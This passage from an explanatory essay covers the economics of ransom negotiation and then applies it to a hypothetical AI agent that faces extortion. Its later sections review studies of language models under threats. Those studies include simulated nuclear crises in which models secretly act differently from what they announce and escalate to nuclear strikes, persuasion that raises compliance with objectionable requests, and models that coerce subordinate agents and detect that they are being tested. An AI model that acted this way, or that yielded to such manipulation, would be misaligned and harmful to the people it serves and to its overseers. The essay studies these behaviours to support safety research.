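4. The first offer is low but believable. Where recent cases have settled for about $10,000, an opening offer of $5,000 might be right. Where they have settled for $100,000, the same offer could anger the kidnappers.
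5. Each later offer is higher, but by a smaller amount. Offers of $5,000, $7,500, $9,000 and $9,600, for example, suggest that the money will run out at about $10,000.
6. If the kidnappers threaten or hurt the hostage, the family offers nothing extra. Otherwise they would do it again, more violently, until it stopped working.
7. The final ransom should cover the kidnappers' costs without leaving them a profit. Specialists then deliver the money and collect the hostage.

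When a family agrees to a ransom quickly, most kidnappers see a chance to demand more, according to The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation*. Carlos Seoane, a negotiator in Mexico City, told the magazine that paying more does not make the hostage safer.

Delay in paying a ransom should lower the price, because a family desperate to get someone back would not wait. This is hard to test because captives who wait longest may also differ in other ways that affect their price. *Pirates of the Mediterranean* (Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy, 2018) addresses this problem using records of thousands of captives whom Spanish teams bought back from North African pirates between 1575 and 1692. News and money took longer to travel between the ports and distant villages, so captives from those villages waited longer however eager their families were. The pirates could not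 distinguish this delay from a deliberate one. Each extra year in captivity lowered the ransom by about 8 percent. Being a year older at capture lowered it by only about 1 percent, so ageing explains little of the fall.

An 8 percent discount is too small to justify a year in captivity, and modern negotiators rarely wait that long. Shortland's sources told her that 81 percent of kidnappings in 2016 ended within a week, according to a review in The Washington Times (2019).

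Negotiators are tempted to pay more to finish early. Shortland's Good Authority article *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016) explains that future victims and their insurers bear most of the cost of a generous ransom. Relief funds face the same free-rider problem. At Lloyd's, insurers share information about settlements, and the market can exclude a firm that breaks the rules. Shortland's *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2016) compares this arrangement to having a single insurer, which would pay for its own mistakes. A developer whose AI model negotiated for many relief funds would be in a similar position.

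Insurers have done less well with ransomware. King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware* reports Shortland's view that insurers paid the first, small demands without question to get their clients back to work. In RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance*, she and two colleagues at the British defence think tank found that cyber insurers had not agreed on how to negotiate or built institutions to stop one another from overpaying.

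### What the survival figures show

About 90 percent of kidnap victims return alive, and more than 97 percent do when professionals handle the case. In kidnappings for money, Shortland puts the hostage's risk of death during negotiations at 9 percent without insurance and 2 percent with it. Control Risks reported that between 2000 and 2014 kidnappers freed the hostages in 85.5 percent of its cases, 6 percent escaped and 2.5 percent died. The final ransom is usually between 5 and 10 percent of the first demand.

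These figures don't fit well with Selten's model, in which an offer below the demand may provoke the kidnapper into killing the hostage. With the temper assumed earlier (a = 0.5), a kidnapper offered a tenth of the demand would kill 45 percent of the time. Real kidnappers seem to treat the first demand as an opening position that they don't expect anyone to meet.

The gap between 9 and 2 percent probably exaggerates what negotiators achieve. Insured people tend to work for large organisations that train and guard them. Most other victims are locals. In Control Risks' *The Global Advisor* (2026), 97 percent of victims in the last quarter of 2025 were citizens of the country where they were kidnapped. Insurers also cannot legally reimburse ransoms to listed terrorist groups, so their record leaves out many of the captors most likely to kill. Most of these numbers also come from companies that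 sell the service.

Prevention also helps explain how insurers keep kidnapping rare. Shortland says it is their first plan, and that in lawless areas it can mean paying whoever holds power locally not to kidnap the client's staff. The payment may look like a guard contract or a community project. If the recipient would otherwise do the kidnapping, the payment is a concession to a threat, but it never appears in the ransom figures because it is made before anyone is taken.

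### Paying less instead of paying less often

An agent can make kidnapping unprofitable by conceding only some of the time, as discussed earlier under probabilistic concession. The insurers try to make it unprofitable by paying nearly every time but keeping the ransom small. For the relief fund, suppose again that a kidnapping costs the kidnapper 0.2 and he wants a ransom of 1.

| Policy | Average harm per kidnapping | Kidnapper's average gain |
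|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 every time | 2 | 0.8 |
| Pay 1 just under 20% of the time | 4.4 | just under 0 |
| Bargain down to 0.2 and pay every time | 1.2 | 0 |
| Refuse every time | 5 | −0.2 |

If bargaining works, it is by far the best of these options for the hostage. It also raises the break-even ratio from 2.5 to about 4.2 (5 divided by 1.2), so flat refusal would have to prevent more than three-quarters of kidnappings to do less harm than bargaining.

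It is hard to get the kidnapper to settle for 0.2 because he has already spent that sum by the time he bargains, so how long he holds out depends on how much he thinks the fund could pay. Insurers hide that amount from him, and families tell him that there is no money left. An AI agent would have trouble hiding its limit, because a kidnapper could rehearse with the same model and find that it would pay up to 4. If the developer fixed the limit at 0.2, a rehearsal would reveal only that lower limit, and the agent would not have to lie.

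Even a well-disciplined ransom market does not abolish kidnapping. Shortland's example of such a market is the Niger Delta, where for many years pirates returned hostages safely within a week for around $10,000. She presents this as a success, and it was one compared with Somalia, but the pirates evidently still found kidnapping worthwhile. Even a ransom that yields no economic profit pays a kidnapper as much as he could earn elsewhere, which may be enough to keep him in business.

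### Somali piracy

Somali pirates held whole ships and crews, and ransoms rose quickly. TerraDaily's *Pirates hoist ransoms for hijacked ships* reports that ransoms averaged $150,000 before 2005 and reached a record $9.5 million in November 2010, for the oil tanker Samho Dream. The yearly figures below are from the World Bank's *Pirate trails*.

| Year | Successful hijackings | Average ransom (millions of dollars) |
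|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 42 | 1.44 |
| 2009 | 48 | 2.20 |
| 2010 | 50 | 3.67 |
| 2011 | 31 | 5.04 |
| 2012 | 15 | 4.04 |

Shipping analysts told TerraDaily that ransom benchmarks often came from owners who gave in too quickly and paid more than the pirates had known they could get. A blog post from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cites the Playa de Bakio, a Spanish fishing vessel. Its ransom of $1.2 million in 2008 was twice the previous record for such a ship and had a lasting effect on later ransoms.

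An owner could still have good reason to overpay. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Somali pirates fight over record ransom*, an analyst named Middleton said of the negotiators, "It makes sense to pay a higher ransom earlier." Suppose an idle ship costs its owner $30,000 a day, and an extra $1 million would bring it home 60 days sooner. The owner saves $1.8 million and comes out $800,000 ahead. But if the payment raises the next 40 ransoms by $50,000 each, other owners pay $2 million more in total.

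De Groot, Rablen and Shortland (2012), in *Barrgh-gaining with Somali Pirates*, analysed 179 hijackings and found that pirates based their demands on what earlier ships of the same type had fetched. Ransoms were highest after negotiations of middling length and relatively low after short or very long ones, so owners who settled quickly did not generally pay more. Payments well above the going rate did the lasting damage, and a quick settlement at the going rate may have done little harm.

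Publicity could also raise the price. In 2011 pirates seized the crew of the Leopard, a Danish-owned ship, and demanded $10 million. The owner said he was nearly bankrupt, and the pirates lowered their demand to $6 million. Then Danish media revealed that he was a multimillionaire, and the pirates raised it to $15 million and later to $35 million. They released the crew after 839 days for $6.9 million. This was not much more than the $6 million they had demanded before the reports, so the main harm from the publicity may have been the crew's longer captivity.

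Ransoms rose partly because some owners paid generously, but De Groot and colleagues found that naval patrols pushed them up as well. Nautilus' *How to Negotiate Like—or Against—a Pirate* (2014) explains that pirates whose costs had risen bargained harder over the ships they did catch. Hijackings fell by 70 percent between 2010 and 2012, but not because owners paid less. The average ransom stayed above its 2010 level, and the World Bank credits navies and armed guards with the decline.

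### The Shalit exchange

Governments bargain under worse conditions than insurers. Kidnappers know they have money, their voters may be following the case, and no shared body punishes governments that overpay. In RUSI's *Closing the Gap*, Shortland and Tom Keatinge argue that secret payments by some governments drive up ransoms for everyone, and that terrorists put pressure on countries that pay by abusing hostages from countries that refuse.

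Israel made its best-known concession publicly, to free Gilad Shalit, a soldier whom the Palestinian group Hamas captured in 2006 and held in Gaza for more than five years. According to *Freeing Gilad Shalit* (Makovsky, 2011), the deal required Israel to release 1,027 prisoners in two phases, including 280 serving life sentences for their part in terrorist acts. Israel had not hurried, but a long delay reduces a captor's demands only if the captor takes it as a sign that the other side can do without the hostage, and Hamas knew how badly Israelis wanted Shalit back.

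Counts of how many released prisoners returned to violence vary widely, mostly because they measure different things.

| Who counted | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center | Detained again, of about 620 sent to the West Bank and East Jerusalem | 12% |
| Israel's defence minister, 2017 | Re-arrested, of all 1,027 | 20% |
| Shin Bet, in a parliamentary report | Returned to militant activity, excluding those who had died | about 75% |
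| Head of Shin Bet, to ministers | Returned to terrorism | 82% |

The lowest figure is from the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *Return of Palestinian terrorist operatives released in the Gilad Shalit prisoner exchange*. Israel Hayom's *A question of cost* (2021) reported the minister's count of 202 re-arrests. According to The Jerusalem Post, the head of Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, included people who had given money or information to armed groups, and said that 15 percent had carried out or planned attacks.

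The average matters little compared with the case of Yahya Sinwar, whom Israel freed in the exchange. He became Hamas's leader in Gaza and organised the attack of 7 October 2023. Michigan Public's *Israel deported Palestinian prisoners to Egypt. Some Israelis question the practice* (2025) puts the number of Israelis killed at 1,144. Two years before the attack, Israel Hayom had counted 10 Israeli deaths in the decade since the exchange, which made its death toll look modest. Nobody can say whether Hamas would have made such an attack without Sinwar. But if his release raised the probability by even one percentage point, that alone added about 11 expected deaths, not counting the Palestinians killed in the war that followed.

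For the relief fund, this harm belongs in D, the loss from meeting the demand. A negotiator can estimate what a kidnapper will do with $10,000 much more easily than what a thousand released prisoners will do over 12 years, and the worst outcome can outweigh all the others combined.

### The exchanges of 2023 to 2025

Hamas and its allies took 251 people into Gaza on 7 October 2023. During a week-long truce that November, they released 105 hostages, some of them foreigners freed under separate arrangements, and Israel released 240 Palestinian women and teenagers. In another truce in early 2025, Hamas returned 33 Israelis, eight of them dead, and Israel released more than 1,700 prisoners. Hamas released the last 20 living hostages in October 2025. Israel freed 250 convicts serving life sentences and 1,718 people it had detained in Gaza during the war in return, according to Hürriyet Daily News'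 *Hamas handed over all 20 living Israeli hostages*.

Ransoms in Somalia set a going rate for later hostages, but the 2011 Shalit exchange does not appear to have done so. Israel released 280 prisoners serving life sentences for Shalit and an average of 12.5 for each living hostage in October 2025. The comparison is rough, because the 2025 deal also covered bodies and a ceasefire, and Hamas had far more hostages to trade. The 2011 exchange, which freed Sinwar, may still have shown Hamas that hostages were worth taking in large numbers.

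In the 2025 exchange, Israel tried to limit the damage by sending 154 of the 250 convicts into exile. The record of exile is mixed. Zaher Jabarin, whom Israel deported to Turkey in the Shalit exchange, later ran Hamas's finances. Mahmoud Issa, one of the men exiled in 2025, had founded a Hamas unit that abducted soldiers to trade for prisoners.

### Governments that detain foreigners

A government can take hostages by arresting them. It needs no hiding place, can hold a prisoner for years at little cost, and can describe the arrest as law enforcement. This makes it harder to establish the baseline that separates threats from other proposals. A proposal to trade the prisoner is an offer if a court would have jailed her anyway but a threat if the police arrested her in order to trade her, and outsiders may be unable to find out which happened.

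Companies and aid organisations, like governments, face this problem. Control Risks reports that Mali's military rulers detained a mining company's employees in November 2024 and released them about a year later, when the company settled a dispute with the government. In July 2025, Burkina Faso arrested eight workers from a Dutch aid organisation on accusations of spying and held them until October.

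The United States officially refuses to make concessions to terrorists, but it does trade prisoners with governments. In December 2022 it exchanged Viktor Bout, a convicted arms dealer, for the basketball player Brittney Griner. Less than four months later, Russia arrested Evan Gershkovich, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*. He went free in August 2024, when Russia and Belarus released 16 people in exchange for eight held in the West, among them Vadim Krasikov, who was serving a life sentence in Germany for murder. The timing fits the idea that the trade for Griner encouraged Gershkovich's arrest. But Russia had been holding another American, Paul Whelan, since 2018, and its relations with the United States had collapsed over the war in Ukraine.

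The American Security Project's *Hostage Diplomacy*, written during Gershkovich's trial, counts 46 Americans and US residents wrongfully detained abroad. It supports negotiating for them but argues that deterrence must fit each government's motives, which range from securing prisoner swaps to recovering frozen assets.

Governments are easier to punish than kidnappers because their location is known. In September 2025, President Trump signed an order that lets the State Department designate a country a "state sponsor of wrongful detention" and impose sanctions, visa bans and travel restrictions on it. Penalties like these make the threat less rewarding, so the United States could keep trading for prisoners without making arrests profitable. Suppose a prisoner swap benefits a government by 10 units and holding the prisoner sets it back by 1. A penalty of more than 9 would remove the profit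 if it stayed in force after the swap. If the United States lifted the penalty as part of the deal, the government would lose little by making the arrest.

### Kidnappings that never happened

The cases suggest that the size and publicity of a concession, and perhaps its speed, can matter as much as whether someone makes one. They do not separate these effects, because payments in the Niger Delta were small, quick and discreet, while the Shalit exchange was huge, slow and public. Somali ransoms were hundreds of times larger than those in the Delta, but Somali pirates also held valuable ships off a coast that no effective government controlled.

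Case studies also cannot show how many kidnappings a firmer policy would have prevented, because they cover only kidnappings that happened. In Hamas's case, Issa's unit was abducting soldiers before his arrest in 1993, so the Shalit exchange cannot have given Hamas the idea of taking hostages. Refusing the exchange in 2011 might have persuaded Hamas to stop, or might only have led to Shalit's death, and the case cannot show which.

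The relief fund would have the same trouble learning from its own files. Suppose it bargains every ransom down to 0.2 and faces 20 kidnappings a year, with a total annual harm of 24. Refusing to pay would raise the harm to 90 if kidnappings fell only to 18, but lower it to 10 if they fell to 2. The records of the 20 negotiations would look the same in both cases.

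## Experiments on how language models respond to threats

Researchers can send an AI model the same ransom demand a thousand times and change one detail, such as the price or the victim, whereas they cannot rerun the Shalit exchange with a firmer Israeli government. But the experiments so far have mostly measured other things, and they provide only a little evidence about whether a model would give in to a threat to a third party.

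An agent has to recognise threats before it can follow a policy of refusing them. An agent that compares only costs cannot distinguish the relief fund's kidnapper from the doctor who charges the same amount. In *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond study how agents built on large language models (LLMs) reason about threats and offers, but not how well agents can use them. *Inter-Agent Influence* lists the paper as forthcoming in 2026. In a related project at FIG, a research fellowship programme, Hammond notes that nobody has a formal theory of threats and offers. Without one, researchers have no agreed answer to hard cases such as the militia that offers to stop killing for a month, so they cannot easily mark a model's answer right or wrong.

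An agent that recognises a threat may still give in to it. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, threats to harm a named person were common, but the targeted agents never gave these threats as their reason for complying. A model's stated reasons can leave out something that influenced it, so the best evidence of a threat's effect comes from comparing what the model does with and without the threat.

### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

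In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear war. Each model could see what its opponent had announced and done over the previous five turns.

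Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and demonstrations as well as attacks, and after 18 percent of those at least as severe as using tactical nuclear weapons. Payne found that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. But the remaining 75 percent of responses may not all have been escalations, since an opponent could also stay at the same level.

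No model made a concession in about 650 decisions, not even the models that backed down. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices.

The instructions gave the models strong reasons not to concede, so this may not mean that they are almost impossible to extort. In one scenario, the declining power was told that backing down would lead to challenges around the world. In another, both sides were told that whoever hesitated faced total annihilation. Payne suggests that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation, or that training had made escalation easier for them to learn than surrender. They may also simply have believed what they were told.

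The 25 percent figure also needs to be compared with how often opponents de-escalated after conventional attacks. If that rate was the same, the nuclear threats had no extra effect. If it was only 5 percent, the threats worked fairly well, even though they usually failed.

Some threats were against third parties, since a leader deciding whether to surrender is rarely the only person at risk. In a contest over resources, Gemini threatened to launch nuclear weapons at the other country's cities unless GPT-5.2 stopped all operations. GPT-5.2 won both of its games in that scenario. But it was playing to hold territory, whereas the relief fund's agent has instructions to minimise deaths. Even if a model ignores a threat to imaginary cities, it might respond differently to a threat against an aid worker in its care.

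#### How opponents used GPT-5.2's restraint

The games show more about what happens when an opponent can learn how a model behaves. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually acted with restraint, and the other models came to expect this and escalated against it. GPT-5.2 lost all four of these games against other models. Payne says it gained credibility for the wrong thing, because its opponents believed it would not hit back. A kidnapper who studied a relief agent's past payments would similarly be learning how the agent responds to threats.

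GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. Without a deadline, it used them in 17 percent of its games. Payne suspects that its restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people prefer, and that this created a high threshold rather than a prohibition. He could not confirm this without access to OpenAI's training details. The deadline games also used different scenarios from the others, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, ransom demands often come with deadlines, and a model that refuses a demand when it has plenty of time may give in as the deadline approaches.

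The few nuclear threats that worked came from models that had already shown they would carry them out. This fits Schelling's and Ellsberg's emphasis on credibility, but it is a problem for a harm-preventing agent, because if the agent gives in only to those who have proved they are serious, threateners have a reason to hurt someone first.

The language of the instructions can also affect how a model responds. In another set of simulated crises, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that Anthropic's Opus model, playing a desperate country, launched nuclear weapons in 90 percent of runs in English and 43 percent in Japanese. Sonnet, another Anthropic model, played a dominant country and launched in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When Sonnet used moral language in English, it almost never launched, but this does not show that the moral language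 caused the restraint. If an agent's willingness to pay a ransom varies as much between languages, a kidnapper could repeat the demand in different languages until the agent paid.

### Threats and accuracy on hard questions

Some users believe that threatening a language model produces better answers. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested this on five models, all now well behind the best ones. They asked each model 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, repeating each question 25 times with each of nine prompts.

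One prompt was the plain question. The others added a threat, an appeal or a promise of money:

- Two threatened the model, with a punch or with a report to human resources.
- An email warned that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly every time.
- One threatened a third party: "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!"
- One told the model to play an expert who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment.
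- One said that the answer was important to the user's career.
- Two offered tips, of a thousand dollars and a trillion dollars.

None of these prompts reliably improved accuracy. On the science questions, only 5 of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, all for two Gemini models, and the effects were generally small. On the engineering questions, 10 of the 40 were significant. The shutdown email made both Gemini models less accurate because they sometimes replied to the email instead of answering the question.

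The cancer prompt produced the largest improvement, raising one model's score on the engineering questions by nearly 10 percentage points. This gain is hard to attribute to concern for the mother, because the same prompt also threatened the model by saying its predecessor had been killed for careless work, and offered it a billion dollars for doing well. The other four models showed no comparable improvement.

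Accuracy on individual questions changed much more, rising by up to 36 points and falling by up to 35. But with only 25 attempts per question and thousands of comparisons, some changes of that size would occur by chance.

Samancioglu (2025) reports stronger effects in 3,390 responses from three models under six kinds of threat, including changes in how certain the answers were and an improvement of 1,336 percent on one measure. That improvement is the largest of many results, so it is weak evidence of the usual effect. Answering more confidently is also different from giving in to a threat.

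### Why accuracy says little about willingness to concede

A model taking a science test is usually already trying to answer correctly, so it gives up nothing by complying when someone uses a threat to demand correct answers. The relief fund's agent, by contrast, has to give up food and medicine to pay a ransom.

The model may also be unable to comply. Suppose it can answer only 40 percent of the questions correctly. It will score 40 percent if it cares nothing about the puppy, and it may score no higher if it would do anything to save the puppy, because motivation doesn't supply missing knowledge. A model that cared about the puppy and one that didn't would behave very differently if someone threatened the puppy and demanded money that they were able to send.

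A fall in accuracy is just as hard to interpret. The Gemini models that answered the email were not defying the threat and may have taken it too seriously. Few models would have reason to believe the puppy existed, since the threatener gave no evidence of it.

A better measure is whether the model complies with a request that it can fulfill but would otherwise refuse. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 126,000 conversations with three newer models and found that principles of social persuasion increased compliance. Persuasion is different from extortion, but the result shows that pressure can change what a model agrees to do, even if threats do not change its accuracy on science questions.

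### What a better test would need

To test whether a harm-preventing agent can be extorted, researchers need to make the agent believe a third party is in danger and demand a substantial sacrifice from it. The threatener must be able to learn from the agent's earlier responses, and the agent must not suspect a test. Payne's games had demands that required such sacrifices and opponents that learned, but a model choosing nuclear options from a menu has good reason to think it is in an exercise. The puppy threat had a third-party victim but met none of the other conditions.

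The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that cooperation in a simple game is weak evidence of how a model will behave in real situations, because models' behaviour depends heavily on context. More complicated experiments are harder to interpret, because a model may fail to cooperate because it reasons poorly, not because it is unwilling. An experiment on extortion therefore needs a realistic setting with a few carefully matched comparisons.

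Researchers could base an experiment on the relief fund. They would give the model an invented charity's email, accounts and payment system, and have it handle several months of mostly routine work.

1. **The danger.** Some emails threaten to kill an aid worker, with evidence that the sender is holding her. The charity's files show that similar kidnappers killed about half of their hostages when nobody paid and a tenth when somebody did.
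2. **The cost.** The ransom comes from the budget for food and medicine, and the model can see which deliveries it would have to cancel.
3. **The threatener.** A separate program tries different demands, deadlines, wordings and languages. It records which ones the model pays and uses the most profitable ones again. Each attempt costs it something, and it stops when it no longer expects to gain.
4. **The memory.** The model begins each month without remembering the last one, as a new copy would, while the threatener keeps its records.
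5. **The comparisons.** The model also receives doctors' bills and flood warnings with the same costs and risks, threats against the charity's money instead of its staff, and empty threats, to see whether it gives in even when it has nothing to fear.

If an experiment is meant to show how a model responds to threats by default, its instructions should not tell the model how to treat them. For example, a prompt in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tells the model always to give in to highly effective threats and never to silly ones, such as a protester's threat to stop watering his own houseplants. Such a prompt is useful for studying a model with a known policy.

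#### What would count as exploitability

To show that the model is exploitable, researchers would have to compare it with a simple program that refuses every threat, using the same threatener against both. They would also need a second threatener that sends threats on a fixed schedule, whatever the response. Seeing the model pay a ransom would not be enough, because paying can sometimes be the less harmful choice.

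Suppose the model pays 60 percent of the time. With the fund's original figures, each threat then causes an average harm of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2, compared with 5 for the program that refuses. The results might look like this:

| Threatener | Threats to the model | Harm with the model | Threats to the refuser | Harm with the refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 20 | 64 | 20 | 100 |
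| Learns from responses | 30 | 96 | 8 | 40 |

When threats follow the fixed schedule, the model does less harm than the program that refuses, but it does more than twice as much when the threatener learns. A researcher who ran only the fixed-schedule version would think the model's payments sensible. The result with the learning threatener would count as exploitability, because the model's own responses attracted the extra threats. If that threatener had sent the model only 10 threats, the harm would have been 32, and the same payments would have been the better policy.

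The model should also keep paying for doctors and flood barriers, because if it stopped, it might be resisting threats only out of indifference to the staff. If it paid to save aid workers but refused to pay when equally serious threats were made against the charity's money, that would show that the threatener was exploiting its concern for other people.

The number of threats in such a test depends partly on how researchers program the threatener. Refusal looks better against a program that gives up after two refusals than against one that keeps trying for a year. Researchers should try several kinds of threatener, but the experiment still could not show how many real criminals would behave like each one. It could show more reliably how often the model pays, how much it pays, and which wordings make it pay.

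Rare payments also matter, because an email costs so little to send that a threatener might recover the expense even if the model paid only 2 percent of the time. At that rate, a test with 20 attempts would have about a 67 percent chance of recording no payments. Researchers would need about 150 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

Keeping the model from suspecting a test may be the hardest part. *Coercion and Deception in AI-to-AI Management* tested models that supervise other models. When the relationship was described as manager and subordinate instead of as equals, all the non-Anthropic models showed high levels of coercion. The description also made the models more aware that they might be in a test. A kidnapping could have the same effect, especially if the charity faced several in a month.

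Researchers could look for signs in the model's reasoning that it suspects a test, but discarding the runs where it does would bias the results if the most serious threats also caused the most suspicion. They could instead randomly vary how realistic the charity's files and emails are, keep every run, and check whether realism changes how often the model pays. If the model refuses in an obvious exercise but pays in a realistic one, its refusals in the exercise are weak evidence of how it would respond to a real kidnapper.

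## Surrogate goals: giving the threatener a harmless target

Whatever policy the relief fund adopts, its agent will sometimes refuse a demand, and the hostage may then die. A surrogate goal is a way to make refusals less deadly. The developer gives the agent an extra goal that nobody else cares about, hoping extorters will threaten that goal instead of a person.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make business decisions for him. His competitor Alice tells the agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. If the agent refuses, Alice wastes $100 and Bob loses customers. Bob could tell the agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as he would about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money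 instead. This threat is as likely to work and costs her the same to carry out, but if the agent refuses, Bob loses nothing.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, while working at the Center. Baumann named it in a blog post the next year, and Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar.

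### Choosing the target

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent that gives itself a strong wish to keep any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. Such spheres almost never occur, so the goal does not interfere with the agent's other plans. The agent could instead care about such a sphere only when someone creates one to carry out a threat, but then it would have to recognise threats, which is hard.

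The target has to be separate from what the agent already values. If the surrogate goal were to prevent murders, a death threat would threaten both the new goal and the old one. The target should also allow for threats of different sizes. If larger spheres are worse, an extorter who wants to apply more pressure can threaten to make a larger one, but if only one sphere matters, he may threaten a life as well.

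Baumann also wants the change to be "threatener-neutral", making threats neither more nor less attractive. This is hard to arrange, because platinum could become cheap, and because making a sphere is legal while threatening to kill someone is not. Burning money partly solves this, since the agent can match the amount burned to the cost of the real attack.

People can't easily give themselves surrogate goals, though Baumann suggests, with some doubt, that strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books may be a human example.

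### Why neither side loses

Suppose a gang demands 1 from the relief fund and threatens to spend 0.2 on an attack that would cause a harm of 10. If the agent has a surrogate goal, the gang can threaten to burn 0.2 instead. Each cell shows the result for the fund, then for the gang.

| What happens | Threat to attack | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| The agent refuses and the gang carries out the threat | −10, −0.2 | 0, −0.2 |
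| The agent refuses and the gang backs down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Let p be the probability that the agent pays, and c the probability that the gang carries out its threat after a refusal. The fund's average loss falls from p + 10(1 − p)c to p, while the gang's average gain stays at p − 0.2(1 − p)c. If p is 0.6 and the gang always carries out its threats, the fund's loss falls from 4.6 to 0.6 and the gang still gains 0.52.

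No values of p and c make either side worse off, so nobody needs to predict how the bargaining would have gone. A change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were, is a safe Pareto improvement. (A Pareto improvement, in economics, is a change that helps someone and hurts nobody.)

The gang is no worse off, but it has no reason to prefer burning money. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni therefore describes an agent that cares slightly more about the surrogate goal than the original one. If the agent treated burning 0.19 as seriously as an attack that costs the gang 0.2, the gang would save 0.01 each time it carried out a threat.

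Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) formalize the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their model, people send representatives to play a game for them. The people agree to have their representatives consider only some of the available strategies and value the outcomes differently, instead of telling them to play the original game as well as they can.

The theory assumes that the representatives never choose an option when another would do better whatever the other side did, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if their options correspond and each player's payoffs in one can be converted to their payoffs in the other by a formula u′ = mu + b, where m is positive. The conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit has this form, and it changes the numbers without changing which day is hotter.

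#### An example in which nobody agrees who should yield

The game of Chicken shows why this can be useful. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, because each expects to do better without it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a version of the coin toss that both drivers should accept even with those expectations.

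| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep going | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A keeps going, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B keeps going | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the game's structure is the same and the drivers should choose as they would have before. They write their choices on paper, reveal them together and follow rules they agreed on in advance. If both wrote "keep going", they draw lots and crash for real only 5 times in 12, for an average payoff of −2 each.

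The other improvements depend on B having the extra option to concede completely. Conceding gives A 8 and B nothing, so B would never normally choose it. Under the agreement, B concedes and A pays some of the 8 back. For example, a payment of 3 leaves A with 5 and B with 3.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 to 9 options per player to find out how often such improvements exist. Allowing the players to pay each other made improvements considerably more common and larger. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because the players could argue over how to share the gains.

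### Limiting damage without deterring threats

An agent with a surrogate goal is supposed to give in as often as it did before. Baumann accepts that it will still lose resources to extorters, who may become more powerful as a result. If the agent resisted threats to burn money more than it resisted threats against people, extorters would go back to threatening people. They might also punish it for adopting the surrogate goal by harming something it really valued. If it gave in more easily than before, it would attract more extortion.

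In the relief fund example, the change could reduce the harm whether the fund pays or refuses. A real kidnapping causes a harm of 2 if the fund pays and 5 if it refuses. A threat to burn money causes a harm of 1 if the fund pays, because the fund still loses the food and medicine, and none if it refuses.

| How often the fund pays | Harm per kidnapping | Harm per threat to burn money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
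| Always | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Half the time | 3.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 20% of the time | 4.4 | 0.2 | 22 |
| Never | 5 | 0 | No limit |

Threats to burn money would have to outnumber kidnappings by this ratio to do the same harm. Surrogate goals therefore help most when the agent usually refuses, because they remove the harm that refusal causes.

Threats could easily become more common, though, because burning money doesn't require a hostage or a hiding place, or risk a murder charge. Suppose the fund gives in to half of all threats and pays a ransom of 1 each time. A kidnapper who spends 0.2 on taking a hostage makes an average profit of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Someone who burns 0.2 only after a refusal does so half the time, and makes 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The agent could ignore anyone who had not first burned 0.2, to match the cost of a kidnapping, but it would still face threats from people who would never have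 kidnapped anyone.

An agent can combine a surrogate goal with a policy of refusing to give in to threats. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that extorters who punish the agent for refusing already have something harmless to attack.

### Testing surrogate goals on language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe was the first experiment on surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked them by hand and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its business directory. The company threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also included a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

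The researchers asked the model whether the target should give in. They collected 20 answers for each version of each scenario, both before and after adding the surrogate goal.

#### Models that never gave in, and models that gave in to anything

In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. A surrogate goal would make no difference to them, since they would treat both kinds of threat alike anyway. Others gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often did so as frequently as with real ones.

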